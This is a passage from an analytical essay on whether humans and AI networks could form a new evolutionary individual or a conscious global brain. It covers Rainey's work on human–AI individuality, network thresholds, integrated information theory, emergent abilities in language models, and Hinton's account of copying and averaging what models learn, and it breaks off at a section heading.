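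McShea objects that human specialisation is mostly behavioural and mostly reversible. A taxi driver can retrain as a nurse, but a neuron cannot become a muscle cell. Many machines are more like specialised cells in this respect, since a crane cannot do the work of a router. General-purpose AI models are an exception, because one model can translate, write programs and answer medical questions.

The clearest match is in how information passes between generations. Speech allowed children to learn things their parents had not shown them, and writing preserved knowledge after everyone who held it had died. Computers copy writing almost without error, and a language model trained on a vast body of it lets a user draw on much of it by asking a question. Yet people continued to reproduce individually after each of these changes. As Carmel, Shavit and colleagues explain, biologists use "major transition"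 for both a new system of inheritance and a new level of individual, and one can occur without the other. There is a strong case that humanity and its machines have a new system of inheritance, but only a weak one that they are a new individual.

### Whether people and AI could descend together

The case that humanity and its machines are becoming a larger organism is weak, but it might become stronger. In *Could humans and AI become a new evolutionary individual?* (2025), the evolutionary biologists Paul Rainey and Michael Hochberg ask whether the growing interdependence of people and AI could produce an evolutionary individual, meaning a unit of selection. To form one, people and AI would have to vary, reproduce and pass on their traits together.

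Proponents' main precedent is the merger of two microbes that produced the complex cell. *Between Cooperation and Convergence* (Max Planck Institute for Evolutionary Biology, 2025) summarises the signs they see today. AI systems influence whom people meet and which jobs they get, people train the AI that then shapes their behaviour, and people rely on it for memory and decisions. In one possible future, humans would supply reproduction and energy while AI served as the information hub. These signs show influence and dependence, but figs and the wasps that pollinate them also depend on each other and remain separate organisms. None of the signs shows that a person and an AI system pass to the next generation together.

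Rainey had already suggested how joint descent could begin. *Major evolutionary transitions in individuality between humans and AI* (Rainey, 2023) describes an experiment with a red strain and a green strain of one bacterium, which differed only in their fluorescent protein. The researchers put equal numbers of each into 60 small wells, where the mixture looked yellow. Every 48 hours they chose 30 wells and used two samples of about 100 cells from each to start the next 60.

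When they chose the wells at random, the green strain had taken over every well after 35 rounds because it grew slightly faster. When they chose the yellowest wells, the mixtures survived. Selection on whole wells outweighed the green strain's advantage even though the strains had not evolved to cooperate and sampling made inheritance unreliable. A sample of 100 cells from an equal mixture typically differs from an even split by about five percentage points. Rainey expects longer selection to favour mutants that hold the mixture together by themselves, after which nobody would need to choose the wells.

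A society could take the role of the researchers. Rainey imagines one in which everyone must carry an AI device and each child receives a device with algorithms copied from the parents' devices. If some pairings of people and devices led to more surviving children, selection would act on the pairings. He thinks governments could engineer this and worries about malevolent uses.

Selection of this kind would be slow. Suppose couples who share assistant A have 2.1 children on average, couples who share assistant B have 1.9, and every child inherits the parents' kind of assistant. If the two kinds start equally common, A's share reaches 73 per cent after ten generations, or roughly 250 to 300 years. Companies now replace their models many times in a decade. If a company gave every family the same new version, the inherited differences would disappear at once.

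Rainey accepts in *Autogenic transitions in individuality* (2026) that today's language models do not fit his scheme. Companies retrain and update them, so they improve and last, but they have "persistence without descent". Such systems can change which people do well without forming a new individual with those people. A new individual could form only if AI systems reproduced as lineages of their own and became partners of human lineages, or if parents passed AI systems to their children as a regular part of growing up.

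Businesses might provide a faster way if they could reproduce. Rainey suggests that a firm could store its routines, knowledge and training methods in a portable AI system. Somebody could then copy the system into a new setting, where it would recruit people and produce a firm much like its parent. Copying could take days instead of a human generation, and markets would favour the firms that copied themselves most reliably. The employees would still have their own children, so the firm would become the unit of selection while they remained replaceable.

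Rainey expects the parts of any new individual to lose autonomy, whichever came first. In the complex cell, one microbe gave rise to the nucleus, while the other became the mitochondrion and lost most of its genes, keeping only 37 in humans. People made AI, but Rainey thinks they could still end up in the mitochondrion's position. Hochberg told the Max Planck Institute that such a change would be "neither anomalous nor necessarily threatening", because earlier losses of autonomy led to more complex and stable forms of life. That may reassure someone who cares about the complexity of life, but it is less reassuring for anyone who would lose autonomy.

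Reproducing as a unit would not by itself make people and AI a single mind, since an oak reproduces as a unit and does not think. Shi (2026), in *From evolutionary individuality to cognitive integration*, asks what further organisation a human–AI composite would need to become a cognitive individual as well as an evolutionary one.

### Whether superhuman intelligence needs a network

In *A Brain in a Vat Cannot Break Out* (2012), Heylighen argued that superhuman intelligence could emerge only in a distributed network of humans, computers and other technologies. He was replying to Chalmers's 2010 philosophical analysis of the singularity. Chalmers had suggested developing the first machines as intelligent as people inside a simulated world and keeping them there until people knew that they were safe. Heylighen objected that intelligence could not arise in a closed system, because it is rooted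 in rich sensory and bodily interaction with the outside world.

Part of this claim has failed. In 2017 AlphaGo Zero learned the board game Go from the rules and from games against itself, then won all 100 games against the earlier version that had beaten the champion Lee Sedol. Go is a small, closed world, but the method also works in mathematics, where a program can check whether a proof is correct. In July 2025 single language models from OpenAI and Google DeepMind reached the gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad, and in 2026 models proved results that professional mathematicians had tried and failed to prove. None of these models has controlled a body. AI has been slower to acquire physical skills, which fits Heylighen's view of what bodily experience teaches.

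Heylighen could answer that no language model is a brain in a vat, because it learns from text that people with bodies wrote and can now search the Web and run programs. But this defence saves only a weaker claim, which does not show that the next advance must come from a network. A model may need a society to produce its training data, as a mathematician needs teachers and books, and still surpass everyone in that society by working alone.

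### The argument from earlier intelligence explosions

James Evans, Benjamin Bratton and Blaise Agüera y Arcas, who all work with a Google research team, reach a conclusion close to Heylighen's by a different argument in *Agentic AI and the next intelligence explosion* (2026). They call the idea of one vast mind improving itself "almost certainly wrong" in its most fundamental assumption. They expect growth like a city's, with billions of people and eventually trillions of AI agents working together, competing and checking one another. Agents can already split into copies, give each copy part of a task and combine the results.

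Bratton and Agüera y Arcas extended the argument in *Artificial symbiotic intelligence* (Bratton, Agüera y Arcas and Manyika, 2026), a September 2026 essay for the DeepMind Institute. It suggests that artificial general intelligence, meaning AI able to do most intellectual work, may come from societies of agents that together can do more than any one model. It describes an agent as something that "appears singular, but is a multitude" (quoted in Neely, *Agent networks*, 2026), because a working agent is a temporary assembly of models, memories and tools. Evans and Agüera y Arcas also helped to organise a working group that month on merging human and machine intelligence, which Google partly funded, according to the Santa Fe Institute's *Could humans live symbiotically with AI?* (2026). The same few people are behind all of these efforts, so the efforts do not provide independent support for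 the argument.

The argument from the past is that earlier jumps in intelligence came from joining minds together, not from improving individual brains, and that AI will develop in the same way. The coming jump would therefore also be plural and social. Evans and colleagues state the premise about AI as an "if", which fits poorly with "almost certainly".

They give three main examples of earlier jumps. Primates became more intelligent as their groups grew, language allowed knowledge to accumulate over generations, and writing, law and bureaucracy then moved social intelligence into institutions. A Sumerian scribe who kept grain accounts did not understand the economy his accounts helped run. The third example supports the premise well, because brains changed little over the past 5,000 years while the abilities of societies grew greatly.

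The primate example supports the idea much less. Researchers who link intelligence to group size argue that life in larger groups favoured larger brains, which improve the individual. Brains in the human line roughly tripled in size over about three million years. Alex DeCasien and colleagues also compared more than 140 primate species in 2017 and found that diet predicted brain size better than social life did.

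The premise that AI will follow the same path has a larger problem. Brains grow slowly over evolutionary time because they need a lot of energy and a baby's head has to fit through the birth canal. For the past hundred thousand years, people could gain much faster by connecting brains than by waiting for better ones. Engineers building AI do not face these limits. The research group Epoch AI estimated in 2024 that the computing power used to train notable AI models had grown four- to fivefold a year since 2010. If minds joined together because individual minds could not improve quickly, that history gives little reason to expect machines that can improve quickly to do the same.

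Major transitions also tend to end in the opposite of what Evans and colleagues predict. An animal's cells form one individual, and most can no longer live alone. If AI followed that path to its end, the agents would become parts of a single larger mind. Evans and colleagues forecast something more like a city, whose residents can leave and may belong to several groups at once. McShea and Nejad Kourki doubt that human societies have undergone a major transition.

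The past cases are also few, and people chose them after knowing how they turned out. A list of only the cases in which minds joined together can't show how often minds stayed separate. Even the biologists' own list has changed, and Szathmáry's 2015 revision no longer counts the origin of sex as a separate transition.

The estimated chance that the next jump will be social depends heavily on which past jumps are counted. Pierre-Simon Laplace's rule estimates the chance that a pattern will continue by adding one to the number of times it has held and two to the number of cases, then dividing the first total by the second. If Evans and colleagues' three examples all count as social, the chance is 4/5, or 80 per cent. Barron and colleagues list four changes in nervous systems, all of which took place inside individual animals. If those count as well, only three of seven past jumps were social,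 and the chance falls to 4/9, or 44 per cent. The rule assumes that the cases are comparable and independent, which these are not, so neither figure is very reliable.

Evans and colleagues also report present-day evidence that reasoning models, which work through a problem in text before answering, improve partly by simulating a debate among several points of view. The debates emerged even though developers had rewarded the models only for correct answers. When the researchers encouraged such debates, the models became more accurate. But the models had learned from human writing, which is full of arguments. One model also played all the parts, so the finding shows that debate helps reasoning, but not that the debate needs more than one system. Experiments that compare groups of agents with single models test the forecast more directly.

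The forecast affects what governments should do. Evans and colleagues argue that fear of a single dominant mind leads to policies against a technology that may never exist. They would put more effort into institutions for people and agents, in which AI systems in one branch of government audit those in another branch or in companies. Such institutions could be useful wherever many agents work together, even if the argument from evolution fails. But giving up precautions against a single powerful system would be safe only if the forecast were reliable.

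## Whether a network could wake up when it grows large enough

Evans and colleagues forecast a city of people and AI agents that would need rules and institutions to work, but other writers think a network could become a mind simply by growing. They reason that brains became minds once they had enough cells or connections, and that computer networks may too, since they are approaching the same size. Vinge's 1993 suggestion that large networks may "wake up" fits this argument, though he gave no size at which it would happen.

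### Ten billion units

In his book *The Global Brain*, Peter Russell, a British writer with a background in physics, noted that a simple cell contains about ten billion atoms and the human cortex about ten billion neurons. He inferred that a new level of organisation appears when roughly that many units become tightly but flexibly linked. Since he expected the world's population to level off near ten billion, he thought people might soon form the next level. According to PCI's *The Global Brain*, a reader's summary of the book, Russell did not treat the figure as exact, and eight billion people might be enough or it might take eleven. He also warned that ten billion neurons need not produce consciousness.

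Mayer-Kress and Barczys (1995), in *The Global Brain as an Emergent Structure from the Worldwide Computing Network*, extended the idea by counting computers as well as people as processors of information. The world's population reached eight billion in 2022, close to Russell's number. About six billion people were online in 2025, according to *Global number of Internet users increases, but disparities deepen key digital divides* (2025), a release from ITU, the United Nations telecommunications agency. Connected devices have passed Russell's number. A market research firm counted 21.1 billion of them at the end of 2025, as Salivio (2026) reports in *Enterprise IoT hits USD $324bn as AI drives autonomy*. Most of these devices are simple, and a defender of the argument could say that they are not linked tightly enough. In that case, the number of units would no longer be enough to predict when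 a mind will emerge.

Russell's figure of ten billion was never secure. Mayer-Kress and Barczys mention in a note that his count of the atoms in a cell leaves out its water, some 40 billion molecules. At three atoms each, the water raises the total to about 130 billion. Heylighen (2011), in *Conceptions of a Global Brain*, calls the argument a coarse analogy and objects that the brain has 100 billion neurons, not ten. This objection works against Russell's chapter *Towards a Global Brain*, where he compares the number of people on Earth to the number of nerve cells in a whole brain. It works less well against his figure for the cortex, because later counts found about 16 billion neurons there. The larger weakness is that Russell had only two cases and picked them because their numbers agreed. Nobody expects a human liver to think, although it has well over ten billion cells, many of them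 directly joined to their neighbours.

Mayer-Kress and Barczys expected new abilities once a network had enough nodes, enough connections per node, enough activity and connections of "the right kind". They did not say how much was enough or which kind was right, so a network that stays mindless can never be evidence against their prediction. They also estimated that a signal takes about 25 milliseconds to pass from one neuron to another and back, and hoped that the Internet would approach such speeds. But by their own figures, the speed of light makes a round trip across the world take at least about 150 milliseconds, six times as long.

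Mayer-Kress and Barczys predicted that brief periods of synchronised activity would be a sign that a global brain was forming. One of their examples was an eight-month project in which some 600 volunteers in more than 20 countries broke a 129-digit code. The volunteers knew what they were doing, so the project shows that the Internet helps people cooperate. Mayer-Kress and Barczys left open whether a global brain would be conscious, and whether people would notice it any more than a neuron notices a thought.

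Kelly proposed a more definite sign for the fourth level of his superorganism, the conscious one. He predicted in *Evidence of a Global SuperOrganism* that the network would develop a map of itself, use the map to control what it does, and include a map of the map. Someone could test this by disturbing the map and seeing whether the rest of the system was disturbed too. The Internet already meets most of these criteria. Its routers share tables of which network can reach which addresses, and together these form a distributed map. When Pakistan's telephone company tried to block YouTube inside the country in 2008, it sent out a false entry that spread to other networks and made the site unreachable in much of the world for about two hours. Nobody took this as evidence of consciousness. The tables contain no map of the map, but an engineer could add one, and that would be no reason to think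 the network had begun to feel.

Unlike Russell, Kelly thought that life, intelligence and consciousness come in degrees, so he did not expect a sudden awakening. The science writer and novelist Damien Broderick expected no awakening at all from a network of this kind. In *Excerpts from The Spike*, Broderick (2001) says that the world telephone network, despite its billions of switches, will never "wake up" at some critical density. He regarded new telephones and cable channels as mere additions. He thought AI programs on very fast machines might wake up, so on his account the program matters more than the number of switches.

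### A threshold that anyone can calculate

Some networks change abruptly as they grow, at a point mathematicians can calculate exactly. Paul Erdős and Alfréd Rényi proved the best-known case in 1960, as *Introduction to graphs* recounts. In their model, each pair of *N* nodes is linked at random with probability *p*, so a node has on average about *c* = *pN* links. With few links, the network consists of many small separate groups. Once *c* passes a certain value, one group, called the giant component, contains a fixed share of all the nodes, however large the network is.

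Let *S* be the share of nodes in the giant component. *Random Combinatorial Optimization Problems* (2019) gives a short way to find it. A node stays outside the giant component only if no other node brings it in. Another node fails to bring it in if the two have no link, which has probability 1 − *p*, or if they have a link but the other node is also outside, which has probability *p*(1 − *S*). These add up to 1 − *pS*. The node has to escape all *N* − 1 others, so 1 − *S* = (1 − *pS*)^(*N* − 1). When *N* is large, the right-hand side becomes exp(−*cS*), which gives

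*S* = 1 − exp(−*cS*).

Fronczak, Fronczak and Hołyst (2003), in *How to calculate the main characteristics of random graphs*, derive the same equation by a different method and show that it agrees with simulated networks of 10,000 nodes.

*S* = 0 always solves the equation. For small *S*, the right-hand side is roughly *cS*. If *c* is below 1, the right-hand side is less than *S* for every positive *S*, so there is no other solution and no giant component. If *c* is above 1, the right-hand side is larger than *S* when *S* is small and smaller than *S* when *S* is close to 1, so the two sides are equal at one positive value of *S*. The table gives the results, with the approximate size of the largest group in a network of a billion nodes.

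| Average links per node, *c* | Share in the giant component, *S* | Largest group among a billion nodes |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0 | a few thousand |
| 1 | 0 | about a million |
| 1.5 | 0.583 | 583 million |
| 2 | 0.797 | 797 million |

Adding only 300 million links raises the number of links per node from 0.9 to 1.5 and makes the largest group more than 100,000 times as large.

Whether a giant component appears in a random network depends on how the links are distributed among the nodes as well as on how many there are. Fronczak and colleagues show that, for any distribution of links, a giant component appears when the average of the squared number of links per node exceeds twice the average number. Suppose that one node in ten has nine links and the rest have none. The average is 0.9, but the average square is 8.1, far more than 1.8, and almost all the linked nodes join into one group.

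Crossing the threshold makes most nodes reachable from one another. *Modelling Epidemics on Networks* (2011) explains that a disease can then spread to a large part of a population, and a message can spread the same way. The equation does not describe what the nodes do with the message. The power grid of the western United States, with 2.67 links per node, is as far past the threshold as many networks that process information. The Internet is already connected, because a machine joins it by connecting to the rest, so this kind of threshold can add nothing more. Since a formula gives the size of the giant component without any simulation, the component is resultant on Bedau's test, so it is not even weakly emergent.

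### What size does for brains

If thought required a network above a certain size, brains should show that threshold, but their sizes do not fit one well. A sperm whale's brain weighs about 8 kilograms, an elephant's about 5 and a human's about 1.4. An African elephant has about 257 billion neurons, three times as many as a person. Long-finned pilot whales have about 37 billion neurons in the cortex alone, more than twice the human number. These animals are clever and probably conscious, so they do not rule out a minimum size, but they show that more neurons alone do not produce more humanlike intelligence. Honeybees have about a million neurons and can learn whether two patterns are the same or different, so any minimum for that ability is far below ten billion.

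Within the human brain, the number of neurons is an even poorer guide to consciousness. About 69 billion of the brain's 86 billion neurons are in the cerebellum, a structure at the back of the head that helps coordinate movement. In 2014 doctors in China reported on a 24-year-old woman born without one. She walked unsteadily and her speech was slightly slurred, but she was conscious and led a fairly ordinary life. Damage to much smaller parts of the brainstem and thalamus can leave a person in a coma.

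### Integrated information and the Internet

The neuroscientist Christof Koch has argued that the Internet might already be conscious. In 2012 he multiplied several billion computers by the hundreds of millions of transistors in each and got about 10¹⁸ transistors, a thousand times the number of synapses in a brain. Slate's *Could the Internet Ever "Wake Up"?* reports the calculation and his remark that it might "feel like something" to be the Internet. He suggested that a large power failure might cause the Internet something like pain.

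Taken alone, this is Russell's argument with a larger number. About five million of the AI chips that Nvidia announced in 2024, with 208 billion transistors each, would also contain 10¹⁸ transistors, even if they were not connected to each other. But Koch also said that a system must have the right connections, drawing on integrated information theory, which the neuroscientist Giulio Tononi first published in 2004. In this theory, a system is conscious to the degree that the whole carries information about its own past and future that its parts do not carry separately. Tononi calls this quantity Φ (phi). To find it, one divides the system where this destroys the least information and measures the loss.

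Two switches show how this works in an early version of the theory. Suppose each switch copies the other's last state. Seeing both switches reveals both of their previous states, which is two bits of information. Seeing only one reveals nothing about that switch's own past, so the whole carries two bits that the parts lack. Now suppose each switch copies itself. The pair still reveals two bits, but each switch alone reveals one, so the whole adds nothing and Φ is zero. Φ would still be zero for a billion such switches, even though they would store a billion bits.

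This is why architecture matters more than size in the theory. The cerebellum has 69 billion neurons, but its Φ should be low because it consists largely of small circuits that work in parallel with little contact. The cortex should have a higher Φ because it is full of loops between regions. Koch told *Wired* in 2013 that whether the Internet could be conscious depends on how integrated it is, since neurons stay connected while computers exchange packets with one partner after another. In *The Feeling of Life Itself* (2019), he argued that ordinary digital computers have hardly any integrated information, whatever program they run, because of their wiring. Linking many of them by cable changes little, because the links between machines are much sparser than those inside each chip.

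The theory does contain a threshold, but it depends on integration rather than size. Among overlapping systems, only the one with the highest Φ is conscious, so a group of people can have a mind of its own only if the group is more integrated than its members. If surgeons joined two brains with more and more fibres, the pair would eventually become more integrated than either brain, and the two minds would become one. People on the Internet are very far from this point. In a 2019 comparison of 17 languages, speakers conveyed about 39 bits a second on average, whereas about 200 million fibres join the two halves of a single brain.

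In 2014 the computer scientist Scott Aaronson showed that, under integrated information theory, a suitable grid of very simple logic gates could have a higher Φ than a human brain while doing nothing intelligent. Tononi accepted that a large enough grid would be conscious, which many readers saw as a reason to reject the theory. A study published in *Nature* in 2025 tested the theory and a rival using brain recordings from 256 volunteers. Integrated information theory predicted that areas at the back of the cortex would stay synchronised for as long as a person saw an image, but the researchers did not find this. The rival theory also failed some of its tests. Nobody can calculate Φ for the Internet, because the calculation involves comparing the ways a system can be split, and a system of only 300 units can be split in two in about 10⁹⁰ ways.

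Dennett granted in his reply to Koch that the Internet is the right kind of material for a planetary mind, but he thought consciousness "unlikely in the extreme". He told Slate that connections in brains serve specific purposes, and that a network people designed for other purposes is unlikely to share enough of the brain's organisation. The physicist Sean Carroll added that natural selection shaped brains over millions of generations and that nothing similar is pushing the Internet towards consciousness. Their argument assumes only that consciousness depends on some particular organisation, which growth by itself is unlikely to produce, so it is compatible with integrated information theory being true.

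### Whether the United States is conscious

The philosopher Eric Schwitzgebel turned this assumption into a problem for materialists, who hold that minds are wholly material. In *If Materialism Is True, the United States Is Probably Conscious* (2015), he first imagined two kinds of alien. One has a brain spread across detachable limbs connected by light signals. The other looks like a mammoth, but its head contains ten million insects instead of neurons. If both behaved as intelligently as people, most materialists would call them conscious. They would then have to accept that a mind need not be in one piece and that its parts can be animals.

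Schwitzgebel then described the United States as a single large object made of people who exchange enormous amounts of information. The country as a whole watches its borders, responds to threats, takes in resources, and keeps records of its own condition. He argued that if aliens that do such things are conscious because of how their matter is organised, it is hard to explain why the United States is not. Without concluding that the country has experiences, he thought that materialists must either accept that it does or find a principle that excludes it, and that any such principle would have strange results of its own.

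One obvious reason to deny that a group of people is conscious is the rule that a conscious being cannot have conscious parts, which also follows from Tononi's theory. Schwitzgebel objected with a case adapted from the philosopher Ned Block, in which tiny conscious aliens gradually replace the particles in someone's body and imitate them perfectly. The person would notice nothing and behave as before, but the rule implies that they would no longer be conscious. In 2015, François Kammerer proposed a narrower rule, that a group is not conscious if it acts as a unit only because its members have the group in mind. Americans pay federal taxes and obey federal laws partly because they know that the United States exists, while neurons know nothing about the person. Schwitzgebel answered that a whole could then gain or lose its experiences because of what its parts thought, even if its own behaviour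 stayed the same.

Materialists can also question the comparison. The imagined aliens are called conscious largely because they hold conversations and describe their feelings. When the United States issues a statement, the minds of the few officials who wrote it explain what it says. The aliens' insects, by contrast, understand nothing the aliens say. This reply removes the best evidence that the country has a mind, but it does not prove that it lacks one.

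The argument is weaker still for the Internet, because the companies, governments and users on it mostly pursue their own goals, while the United States pursues goals and defends itself as a unit. The argument also does not include a size at which a mind would appear. A country of three million people could meet Schwitzgebel's description as well as one of three hundred million.

### Sudden abilities in language models

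A network could also "wake up" in the sense of gaining new abilities, whether or not it felt anything. Language models, which learn to predict the next piece of a text, seemed to offer direct evidence that this can happen past a certain size. In 2022 Jason Wei and colleagues called an ability emergent if small models lack it and larger ones have it, so that nobody could have predicted it by extrapolating from the small models' results. In one of their examples, arithmetic with two- and three-digit numbers, the smaller versions of OpenAI's GPT-3 scored close to zero, but scores rose sharply at 13 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers in which a model stores what it has learned.

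Rylan Schaeffer, Brando Miranda and Sanmi Koyejo replied in 2023 that many of these jumps came from how researchers scored the tests. Suppose an answer has five digits and a model must get all of them right. If it gets each digit right half the time, it gets 3 per cent of answers right. At 70 per cent per digit, it gets 17 per cent of answers right, at 90 per cent it gets 59, and at 98 per cent it gets 90. A steady improvement on single digits looks like a sudden one on whole answers. In a large collection of tests, more than 92 per cent of the supposed emergent abilities appeared under two scoring rules that gave no credit for partly right answers. When Schaeffer and colleagues gave partial credit on GPT-3's arithmetic, the jump became a smooth rise.

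People who use a model for sums still care whether the whole answer is right, so a jump in that score can matter even when its cause is gradual. The dispute is about whether anything inside the model changes abruptly, and a phenomenon called grokking suggests that sometimes it does. Alethea Power and colleagues trained small models on clock-like arithmetic, in which numbers return to zero after reaching a fixed limit. The models first memorised their examples and did no better than chance on new ones. After much more training, they suddenly got nearly all the new ones right. In 2023 Neel Nanda and colleagues looked inside such a model and found that the general method had been forming gradually well before the score jumped. Noa Rubin, Inbar Seroussi and Zohar Ringel modelled grokking in a simple network as a competition between two stable states, one that memorises and one that generalises.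 In their model, the network switches abruptly when the second state becomes more stable than the first.

Hong and Hong (2025), in *Evidence of Phase Transitions in Small Transformer-Based Language Models*, looked for such a switch in ordinary language learning. They trained a model with only 3.6 million parameters to write Shakespeare's text letter by letter. Early in training, its output changed from fragments to real words. Average word length, the number of correct words and the variety of vocabulary all shifted at about the same point, while the usual measure of prediction error showed no jump. They conclude that abrupt reorganisation does not require a large model, and that a scoring illusion is unlikely because several measures changed together. But a five-letter word is correct only if all five letters are, so Schaeffer's arithmetic could explain much of the change. The other measures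 are calculated from the same words, so they are not independent of the number of correct words.

A smooth error curve can also hide real jumps, because it averages over everything a model is learning. If a model learns a thousand skills abruptly but at different times, its average error falls smoothly. In 2025, Sara Kangaslahti, Elan Rosenfeld and Naomi Saphra separated the error into groups of examples on which the model improved in similar ways, and found sudden gains on particular skills that the overall average concealed. So abrupt changes inside models may be common, even though many of the jumps that Wei and colleagues reported depend on the scoring.

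In all these experiments, a training procedure kept adjusting the model to reduce its errors. Before training, a model with a trillion parameters produces gibberish, just as a small one does. Greater size allows training to achieve more, but in grokking a model gained an ability through further training without growing. The Internet grows without any procedure that corrects the whole of it towards a goal. A company could train one model across thousands of connected machines, and that model might suddenly gain an ability, but connecting the machines would not by itself produce it.

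## The case that evolutionary history holds no precedent

A company that trains one model across thousands of machines can then copy it onto thousands more, and each copy has every ability the original learned. No animal can pass on everything it has learned to its offspring in this way. People who expect very large networks to produce something without precedent start from facts like this. They argue that natural selection has tried only what living things could reach by small inherited steps, and that digital networks can do things evolution never produced because they don't have to develop that way.

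The conclusion that evolutionary history holds no precedent matters only if the mechanism is new. Taken literally, it would also apply to bicycles, which evolution never produced and which did not make biology a worse guide to anything.

### How much small steps limit evolution

The nerve that controls most of a giraffe's voice box runs from the brain down the neck, loops around an artery near the heart and climbs back up, a detour of several metres. In the fish from which giraffes descend, a similar nerve took a nearly direct route past the heart. An engineer could have moved the nerve, but each generation inherited its parents' layout with only slight changes, so the loop stretched as necks grew longer.

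A mutation changes any given letter of the human genome in roughly one birth in a hundred million. About a hundred billion people have ever lived, so nearly every possible single-letter change has occurred many times. A change that helps only if two particular letters mutate in the same birth needs at least 10¹⁶ births, a hundred thousand times as many as there have been. The two mutations can also occur one after the other, but only if the first does so little harm that its carriers leave descendants, whereas an engineer can keep a half-finished design that does not work yet.

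Some evolutionary steps were large, however, such as the merger that produced the complex cell. Momennejad and Raileanu (2026), in *A Compositional Framework for Open-ended Intelligence*, treat evolution as proof that novelty can keep coming from building blocks that organisms reuse and recombine. Agüera y Arcas and Manyika, in *AI Is Evolving*, similarly attribute the growing complexity of life to existing parts joining to make larger ones. It remains true, though, that every intermediate form had to live and reproduce.

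In *Cognition spaces*, Solé, Seoane and colleagues (2026) looked for forms of cognition that evolution has not produced. They treat cognition as a capacity, found in different degrees, to sense, process and act on information, and they place organisms, machines and mixtures of the two on three maps. One map covers systems without neurons, such as slime moulds; another covers animals, robots and AI programs; and the third covers human-machine pairs. Palaeontologists have used such maps since the 1960s, when David Raup showed that real shells fill only a small part of the range of shapes that a simple geometrical rule can generate.

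The map of animals and machines has axes for computational complexity, interaction between agents, and agency, meaning how far a system acts to keep itself going. Animals spread widely along the agency axis, while machines cluster at high computation and low agency, leaving a large gap. Solé and colleagues do not think minds in the empty regions are impossible. Evolutionary history, energy limits and the needs of particular ways of life shaped which minds evolved, and researchers tend to build what suits their equipment. One region filled only recently, because people had almost no long, abstract conversations with machines before language models.

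The maps support the claim that evolution left much untried, but they are weaker evidence than they look. Positions on them are relative judgements, not measurements, and Solé and colleagues acknowledge that some of the axes depend on one another. Dependent axes can leave much of a map empty, just as a chart of people's height against leg length would be mostly empty because tall people have long legs. Solé and colleagues also judge that engineers are still far from matching what evolution has found among living bodies.

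They think mixtures of living and artificial parts are most likely to fill the gaps. The slime mould *Physarum polycephalum* spreads irregularly when nothing confines it, but in a maze containing food, its network of tubes settles on short routes between the food sources. The walls limit where the mould can grow but contain no information about the best route. In other experiments, robots that gave off the right social signals joined groups of insects and swayed the group's decisions, even when outnumbered.

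### What limits a digital network

Digital networks have histories that limit them too, as the slow move to the Internet's new addressing system showed.

Like evolution, training a model consists of many small steps. At each step, the training procedure calculates how to change every parameter to reduce the model's errors, then adjusts them all slightly, whereas mutations have no such guidance. A half-trained model that produces gibberish can still continue training, because it does not have to survive and reproduce as an organism does. So the premise that digital networks escape the limits on evolution is right about the need to survive at every stage, but wrong about the need to change in small steps.

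Another possible limit is that systems that learn mostly from human writing can recombine human concepts but cannot form new ones from raw observation. Genewein, Franklin and colleagues (2026) call this the abstraction barrier in *From AGI to ASI*, a Google DeepMind report on how AI might develop once it matches the typical person. They imagine a modern model trained on as much text as today's models, all of it written before Newton. They think it highly improbable that such a model could reason its way to general relativity without calculus or the idea of universal gravitation.

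Nobody has run this experiment, and no person of that time could have got there alone either. Genewein and colleagues also mention AI runs that produced a proof about the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids flow. People had already framed that problem, so the proof does not show whether a model can form concepts of its own. If the barrier is real, digital networks are still bound by the limits of human culture, though not by those of genes. Genewein and colleagues think that large groups of models might still go far beyond any person, and that learning directly from the world might remove the barrier.

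### Copying and merging what a network has learned

The strongest candidates for real novelty come from the distinction between mortal and immortal computation that the neural-network pioneer Geoffrey Hinton draws in *Will Digital Intelligence Replace Biological Intelligence?* (2023). A computation is mortal if it depends on the peculiarities of the hardware that learned it. A brain's computation is mortal because its synapses suit its own neurons. What it knows therefore dies with it, and a teacher can pass knowledge on only by getting a pupil to imitate the results. Digital computation is immortal because the same model can run on any suitable computer, and a stored copy preserves it even if all those computers are destroyed.

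Making a model that can outlast the machine it runs on takes energy, because the machines have to behave exactly as specified. A brain that runs on 20 watts for 20 years uses about 3.5 megawatt-hours. Researchers estimated that training GPT-3, OpenAI's language model of 2020, took about 1,287 megawatt-hours. But a company can copy a trained model as often as it likes, which is impossible with an educated person. Once there are about 370 copies, training has used less energy per copy than the person's brain used in those 20 years.

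The nearest biological counterpart to a copied model is a clone. For much of the year, aphids give birth to genetically identical daughters, but the daughters inherit none of their mother's experience. Bacteria come closer, because many of them cut a short piece of DNA from an attacking virus and store it in their own genome, which lets their descendants recognise that virus. The descendants inherit an exact record of something that happened to an ancestor, but only of this one kind of event.

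Genes are immortal in Hinton's sense. Bacteria that carry the human gene for insulin make human insulin, because nearly all living things read the genetic code the same way. Agüera y Arcas and Manyika point out that the mathematician John von Neumann worked out by 1951 that a self-reproducing machine needs a copyable tape of instructions, two years before biologists discovered the structure of DNA. Exact copying is billions of years old, but copying everything a large network has learned in its lifetime is different in kind, because no brain has ever copied everything it learned.

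Copying a model is also fast. A model with a trillion parameters of one byte each holds eight trillion bits, which a link of 100 billion bits a second carries in 80 seconds. At the 39 bits a second that people convey in speech, the same amount would take about 6,500 years. This overstates the disadvantage of speech, which can teach without transmitting synapses one by one, but the low rate helps explain why schooling takes years.

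Identical copies of a model can also pool what they learn. Suppose three copies read different books, and training finds that one connection should change by +0.03 in the first copy, −0.01 in the second and +0.04 in the third. Every copy then changes that connection by the average, +0.02. The result is the same as if one model had read all three books before adjusting itself. Hinton, in *Can the brain do weight-sharing?*, ranks this as the most significant of several ways artificial networks share parameters.

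Hinton says this is why chatbots can learn thousands of times more than any one person. The figure is plausible. Someone who read 250 words a minute for eight hours a day would get through about 3 billion words in 70 years. Meta trained its Llama 3 models on more than 15 trillion tokens, or roughly 11 trillion words, about 3,700 times as much.

Bacteria also pool solutions, as Vinge noticed. In the 1950s, Japanese researchers found dysentery bacteria that resisted several antibiotics at once and could pass this resistance to other gut bacteria through a small ring of DNA. But a bacterium receives a few whole genes, and they spread only if their carriers do well. Averaging networks blends millions of slight changes that might each be useless alone. Bacteria of different species can trade genes, but averaging works only between near-identical copies of a network, because connection number five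 billion must do the same job in each. Pooling is old, but pooling by averaging has no close precedent. Two brains cannot average their synapses because no synapse in one corresponds to a particular synapse in the other.

However, copies cannot learn everything by sharing records. Genewein and colleagues note that watching what others did is not always enough to learn how to make decisions. For example, if a driver always brakes when a warning light comes on, records of their driving won't show what happens when a driver doesn't brake.

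### Redesign, speed and bodies

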